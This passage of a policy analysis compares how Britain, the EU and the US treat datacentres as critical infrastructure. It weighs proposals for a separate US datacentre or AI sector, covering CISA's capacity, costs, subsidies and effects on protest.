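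NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The British bill borrows some of this but is "much more limited", according to Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*. It may be broader in one respect, because NIS2's definition of a datacentre service excludes buildings of any size that a company runs purely for its own purposes. The company may still be covered for another reason, such as selling cloud computing. An AI developer that trained models in its own 100-megawatt building would be well above the British threshold, but in the EU it might be able to argue that NIS2 didn't apply.

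### The American sectors

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress wrote this definition in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. The definition depends on the consequences of a loss, so a datacentre could meet it even if nobody has announced that it does.

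For everyday work, the government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors:

- chemicals, critical manufacturing, dams, energy, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste;
- communications, information technology and financial services;
- food and agriculture, healthcare and public health, and water and wastewater;
- commercial facilities, the defence industrial base, emergency services, government services and facilities, and transport.

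Each sector has at least one sector risk management agency, the federal agency assigned to work with it on security. The Energy Department covers energy, the Treasury covers financial services, and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water. By law, the agency assesses risks to the sector, shares information with companies and helps them prepare for and manage incidents. In this role it doesn't investigate crimes and has no general power to give companies orders, though some of these agencies are also regulators.

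Datacentres don't have their own critical infrastructure sector, though some people have proposed one. A company that stores data or runs software for others normally falls under information technology, and one that carries data traffic falls under communications. CISA, the US federal cyber and infrastructure security agency, is responsible for both sectors, so splitting a datacentre between them causes less trouble than it would if each had a different agency.

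Responsibility is more divided when an attack hits the power supply. If a gunman disabled the substation feeding an AI campus, the Energy Department would work with the utility, CISA would work with the datacentre, and the FBI or local police would look for the gunman. The datacentre's owner might need information from all of them.

Membership of a sector also affects reporting. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a 2022 law will require many critical infrastructure companies to tell the agency about major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its original October 2025 deadline for the rule. The law covers cyber incidents, so an operator wouldn't have to report an ordinary arson under it.

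### ANCHOR-CI and what it replaced

American companies own most of this infrastructure and much of CISA's help is voluntary, so the system depends on officials and companies being willing to talk to each other. Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* describes how they did so from 2006 through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Government agencies sat on one set of councils and companies on another, and they met to discuss physical and digital risks.

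CIPAC's main value was its exemption from the rules that normally require groups advising the federal government to hold open meetings and publish their papers. The Department of Homeland Security granted the exemption under the Homeland Security Act because a power company, for example, won't describe its weakest substation in public.

The Trump administration abolished CIPAC in March 2025, which alarmed infrastructure operators, according to Smart Cities Dive. CISA announced its replacement, ANCHOR-CI (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure), on 1 July 2026. During those 16 months, companies could still speak to individual officials, but they had lost the main protected setting for doing so as a group. The attacks on Ron Gibson's and Sam Altman's homes happened in this period, when datacentre companies had new reasons to share information.

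ANCHOR-CI can have sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). Police and intelligence officials can take part alongside companies. Regional councils could be the most useful for datacentres. A council in Northern Virginia could bring together the cloud companies, the electricity supplier and the county police, who would otherwise belong to different sectors or to none.

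CISA now has much more control over the councils, which companies used to organise themselves and whose leaders they chose. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* reports that the councils, their leaders and their members now need CISA's approval, and that CISA's director can appoint extra participants. This should make the councils more consistent and could stop a few large firms from running one to suit themselves. It could also make companies more careful about criticising the agency that decides whether they may attend.

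FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, welcomed the new arrangement because Chinese hackers are seeking lasting access to American infrastructure, and companies need a trusted place to exchange warnings quickly. That trust may take a while to return, because companies have already seen the government abolish one such body with little warning. ANCHOR-CI runs for two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it, according to The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure*. The councils can only advise, so they cannot make a company buy a generator or a police force send a patrol.

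### Police powers, guards and money

In Britain, critical status gives police no extra power to stop, search or arrest anyone. Laws that protect particular places use their own definitions. The Public Order Act 2023, for example, made it an offence to interfere with "key national infrastructure". The list in the Act as passed, which ministers can add to, includes roads, railways and oil terminals but not datacentres.

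Ministers could also declare a datacentre a "prohibited place" under the National Security Act 2023, which would let police order people away from it. They would have to identify the site in regulations, giving up some of the secrecy they keep around the list of critical infrastructure.

The status brings no guards either, but a government can arrange them separately. Ministry of Defence Police protect some British gas terminals, and in 2008 Parliament passed a law that lets ministers recover the cost from the gas industry. Ministers could do the same for a few datacentres if they thought the risk justified it, but they would need to decide who would pay and find the armed officers.

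Critical infrastructure status doesn't guarantee operators any financial benefit. Some British datacentres can get a quicker grid connection, which may be worth a great deal, but this comes from the Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary agreement published in October 2026, and not from the status. To qualify, a site must be "strategic" and meet tests such as high environmental standards (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). EU governments may give critical entities financial help when the public interest justifies it, but they don't have to.

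| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Police powers** | No change. Ministers can protect a named site under other laws. | No change. National law decides. | No general change, but police may use counter-drone powers to protect a site they judge critical. |
| **Guarding** | The operator's job. Officials advise and help to coordinate the emergency response. | The operator's job. NIS2 requires some physical security. | The operator's job. CISA's advice is mostly voluntary. |
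| **Reporting** | No duty from the status itself. The bill would require reports within 24 and 72 hours. | Under NIS2, reports within 24 hours, 72 hours and a month. | Major cyber incidents within 72 hours, once CISA's rule is in force. |
| **Money** | No automatic funding. The bill would add costs and possible fines. | Governments may help critical entities but need not. Operators risk fines under NIS2. | No automatic funding. |

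## Whether AI should be critical infrastructure

Several American experts want to add a 17th sector to the government's list of critical infrastructure, but they disagree about what it should cover. One proposal is a sector for datacentres. Another would combine datacentres with the cloud companies that use them, and a third would cover AI as a whole, including models and chips. The choice matters because an AI sector could include a chip factory but leave out a small datacentre that stores hospital records.

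### The hearing in April

On 29 April 2026 a House subcommittee asked four witnesses how the government should protect datacentres. Its chair, Andy Ogles, complained that current arrangements don't make clear which agency should lead when someone attacks a datacentre.

Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, thought datacentres would benefit from their own coordinating council. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the think tank FDD, suggested a single sector for datacentres and cloud providers, because the same companies own much of both. Samuel Visner, who chairs an organisation that shares warnings about threats to satellites, agreed that datacentres should be treated as critical infrastructure. The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, took no position on a new sector, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data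 centers*.

The trade publication MeriTalk reported instead that all four witnesses wanted to copy Britain, which it said recognises datacentres, space and telecommunications as separate sectors. But Algeier was quoted as saying that datacentres are already part of discussions about critical infrastructure, which sounds more like a defence of the present system. Britain is also a poor model for a separate sector, because its ministers class datacentres as a sub-sector of communications.

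The witnesses' written statements were more cautious than their answers to legislators' questions. Visner (2026) wrote almost entirely about space. Mayer warned against new layers of bureaucracy. Montgomery formally asked for a space sector, but on datacentres he asked only that CISA explain how they fit into the existing sectors. Support for a datacentre sector came in short answers, and no witness had submitted a plan for how it would work.

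### Two more detailed proposals

*Securing the Stack* (June 2026), a report by the American Security Project think tank, recommends a critical infrastructure sector for AI datacentres, with CISA in charge. The sector would cover only sites with more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand for AI, the threshold in a 2025 executive order. The president could create it by amending the 2024 memorandum that lists the existing 16 sectors. The think tank also wants federal minimum security standards, and more money and staff for CISA.

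It argues that datacentres have no lead agency, and that no federal rule requires background checks on everyone with access to an AI datacentre. The first complaint is overstated, because CISA is already responsible for both sectors that datacentres fall into. The second is a real gap, but creating a new sector wouldn't close it, because someone would still have to write the rule and CISA has no general power to impose one.

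Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, proposes a much wider sector in its August 2026 report *The Invisible Backbone*. The sector would include any organisation or facility whose main purpose is to develop, train or run AI. This covers models and their weights, datacentres, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

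The table shows what each version would probably cover.

| | All datacentres | Large AI datacentres | Datacentres and cloud | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small datacentre storing hospital records | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Very large site that trains AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that runs a general cloud service | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model weights | Only the building | Only the building | Only the building and cloud service | Yes |
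| AI chip factory | No | No | No | Yes |

### Does AI qualify as a sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation applies four tests that CISA proposed in 2021:

1. The sector's parts provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions don't adequately manage its risks.
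4. It would benefit from the coordination that the status brings.

In 2024 the Biden administration considered but declined to add two other critical infrastructure sectors, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology). Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that separating it made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no existing regulator has authority over the whole range of AI's risks, and that other industries don't have to worry about stolen model weights or poisoned training data. Many services also depend on a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect every service built on it.

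This argument supports including models more than datacentres, because a fire or a power cut does much the same damage whether a datacentre runs AI or payroll software. The reason officials gave for refusing to make space a critical infrastructure sector also applies to AI, which is spreading through every other sector.

Model weights present an unusual risk, but the legal definition of critical infrastructure doesn't cover their theft well. The 2001 law bases the definition on the harm that would follow if a system were incapacitated or destroyed, and copying weights does neither. An AI company could still qualify because of the harm an outage would cause, and CISA could then help it guard against theft as well. But a company whose models few people use would be hard to include, however dangerous its weights might be if stolen.

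### No decision yet

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the president or Congress had created any of these sectors. Suhas Subramanyam's bill would make CISA identify critical datacentres but wouldn't give them their own sector. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House, 2026), a discussion draft from June, calls only for a report on the security of model weights, datacentres and open-source software.

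The American Security Project suggests that Congress could instead pass H.R. 5927, a bill on power for advanced technologies. The think tank says the bill would extend the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put urgent orders ahead of others, to some AI projects. That might help a company get a transformer sooner, but it would not give datacentres a lead agency.

In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems. The programme does not appear to have changed the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

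### Why an operator may spend too little on security

Datacentre companies already have good reasons to protect their buildings. The main argument for a new sector, and for involving the government, is that much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions disrupted banks, Delta Air Lines, the messaging service Signal and many other businesses. According to Montgomery's written testimony, the outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Nobody had attacked Amazon, and he expected sabotage to do more damage.

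Suppose, for illustration, that a datacentre has a 1% chance each year of a serious attack that would cost its operator $200 million and everyone else $800 million. Averaged over many years, the loss is $2 million a year for the operator and $8 million a year for everyone else.

Extra guards and barriers would halve the chance of an attack and cost $3 million a year. They would save the operator $1 million a year on average, and everyone else $4 million. The total saving of $5 million makes them worth the cost to society as a whole. But the operator will probably refuse, because it would pay the full $3 million and save only $1 million.

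The example doesn't show that the datacentre should be in a new critical infrastructure sector. There are at least three more direct ways to change the operator's decision:

- **Regulation.** The government could require the guards and barriers.
- **Liability.** The law could make the operator pay for part of other people's losses. If it had to pay half, the measure would save it $3 million a year, and it would break even.
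- **Subsidy.** The government could pay $2 million of the yearly cost, which would also let the operator break even.

The advice, warnings and free services that come with critical infrastructure status would persuade the operator to buy guards and barriers only if they changed its estimate of the costs and benefits. Suppose officials had secret intelligence that the chance of an attack was really 4% a year. The guards and barriers would then save the operator $4 million a year, and once the operator knew this, it would buy them without being required to.

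The result also depends on numbers that nobody knows for a real datacentre. If the chance of an attack were only 0.5% a year, the measure would save society $2.5 million and wouldn't be worth buying. The customers might also be able to avoid most of their losses more cheaply by keeping backups elsewhere.

Attackers may also respond to better security by choosing another target. If half of the attacks prevented at this site happened at a similar one instead, society's saving would again fall to $2.5 million. This is a reason to set standards for all important sites together. A council for a new sector could help write them, but so could the existing councils.

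### Would a new sector add anything?

Datacentre companies already take part in the two existing sectors. Algeier's organisation has datacentre, cloud, chip and AI companies as members, and a special group for datacentres. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, pointed out in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore add a company such as OpenAI without waiting for the president to change the list.

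Supporters of a new sector can reply that two broad sectors have given datacentres too little attention. The last publicly available plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, before large language models were widely known. CISA gave government auditors a newer version in 2025, but Montgomery could not find it online. Creating a sector would at least press officials to write a plan for it. Congress could get the same result by requiring CISA to update all its plans every two years, as Montgomery recommends.

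A bigger difficulty is that CISA may lack the staff to do the work. In April Montgomery testified that, by the agency's own assessment, 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, and that the president's budget would cut its funding by another $707 million. Press reports said the division that deals with companies had lost up to 95% of its staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that "policymakers trade substance for ceremony" if CISA loses capacity while datacentres become more important.

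Krell's company sells security services, so he stands to gain from more spending on them, but his point is sound. A new sector might help CISA argue for more money, but that hasn't worked well in the past. Congress gave the agencies responsible for each sector more duties in 2021, and two years later government auditors found that the agencies lacked the funds to carry them out. If CISA took on a 17th sector with the same staff, it would have less time for the water companies and hospitals it already helps.

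Hayden also expects agencies to fight over which one leads, partly because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had prominent roles in the Trump administration's AI policy. He compared this to the long effort to create a space sector, in which everyone in government had to agree on one lead agency. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from the new White House group. Experts thought its absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

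Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote *The Invisible Backbone*, says CISA is the best choice because it already works across many sectors and government departments. Two agencies could also share the job, as they do in some existing sectors. For example, CISA could handle the buildings and the Commerce Department's AI centre could advise on models. Sharing the job might settle the argument sooner, but a company under attack would need to know which agency to call.

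Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to get critical infrastructure status eventually. But he doubts that simply adding another sector will achieve much, because the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they function.

### Public money for rich companies

Critical infrastructure status can bring free help, including cybersecurity software, intelligence about threats and assistance after an attack. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the market, according to Montgomery's figures. They can easily afford to buy most of this help themselves, so taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for it.

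Some government help is worth giving even to rich companies. Only the government can share secret intelligence, and sharing it with one more company costs little. A warning that prevents an attack also protects a hospital that uses the same building. There is less reason for the government to provide guards, fences and software, because the company can buy them and pass the cost on to its customers.

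The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to invest at least $500 billion more than planned in AI computing, and $2 billion more in physical and digital defences. If these figures are roughly right, the defences would add about 0.4% to the cost of computing. An industry that can raise $500 billion shouldn't need a subsidy for the defences. Smaller operators might need one, especially if they serve hospitals or local government.

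Congress seems unwilling to give datacentres more money. The House has voted overwhelmingly to make state regulators consider charging datacentres for the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would deny AI datacentres a tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Any critical infrastructure sector that came with large subsidies would face the same opposition.

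### The effect on protest

Federal critical infrastructure status could make harsher state laws easier to pass, though it doesn't itself create new crimes. Since 2017 many American states have raised the penalties for trespassing at or damaging sites they call critical infrastructure, often after protests against oil pipelines. Louisiana, for example, made trespassing at a pipeline site punishable by up to five years in prison. These laws have their own lists of sites, so a new federal sector wouldn't automatically add datacentres, but a state legislator could cite the federal decision as a reason to add them.

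Some supporters already write carelessly about protest. The American Security Project claims that "protesters and anti-AI groups" have launched homemade explosives at datacentre equipment, but doesn't say where or when. Anyone who did this committed a serious crime, and calling them protesters groups them with residents who hold up signs at a planning meeting. Some police intelligence bulletins have done something similar.

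The status could also lead to new powers for companies. Representative Matt Van Epps has introduced a House version of Tom Cotton's bill, which would let some owners of critical infrastructure bring down drones, perhaps including those flown by campaigners. A critic quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation called the bill "the privatization of a sovereign enforcement power".

Supporters can fairly answer that critical infrastructure status doesn't have to have these effects. Congress or the president could state that it doesn't change criminal penalties, give companies police powers or justify collecting information about lawful protest. None of the proposals described here includes such a statement. It wouldn't bind state legislatures, but it would make the federal decision harder to use as an excuse.

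### Which sites are essential?

Most AI work could stop for a day without endangering anyone. If a fire closes a 300-megawatt site that is training a new model, the company may lose a great deal of money and release its next product months late, but no existing service stops. People could die within the hour if a fire closes a five-megawatt datacentre that runs a city's ambulance dispatch, unless there is a working backup.

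The American Security Project's threshold would include the first site and exclude the second. A size threshold is easy to check and would keep the number of sites manageable, but it measures how much electricity a site uses, not who depends on it. A more promising idea, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, is to identify "systemically important" organisations within the sector and give them priority. Officials would have to find out which services would stop if a site failed, how soon people would be harmed, and whether another site could take over.

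Usage figures don't answer these questions. In a 2024 survey by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, 64% of American federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, but many of them could presumably work without it for a day. The federal government also lists more than 440 "high-impact" uses, in which AI's output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people or national security. These uses deserve a closer look, but even here some agencies could return the decisions to staff, at least for a while.

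Organisations may find it harder to work without AI as they get rid of the staff and paper systems they used before, so officials would need to review the list of critical sites every year or two. They should also be willing to remove sites, since a datacentre may stop being essential once its customers have tested backups in another region.

CISA could start this work without creating a new sector. It could add the most important AI companies to existing sectors and ask hospitals, utilities and emergency services which datacentres and models they rely on. Congress could then require minimum security at the most important sites, whether or not they run AI. The case for a separate AI sector would be stronger if CISA found that protecting models needed expertise and authority that the existing sectors couldn't provide.
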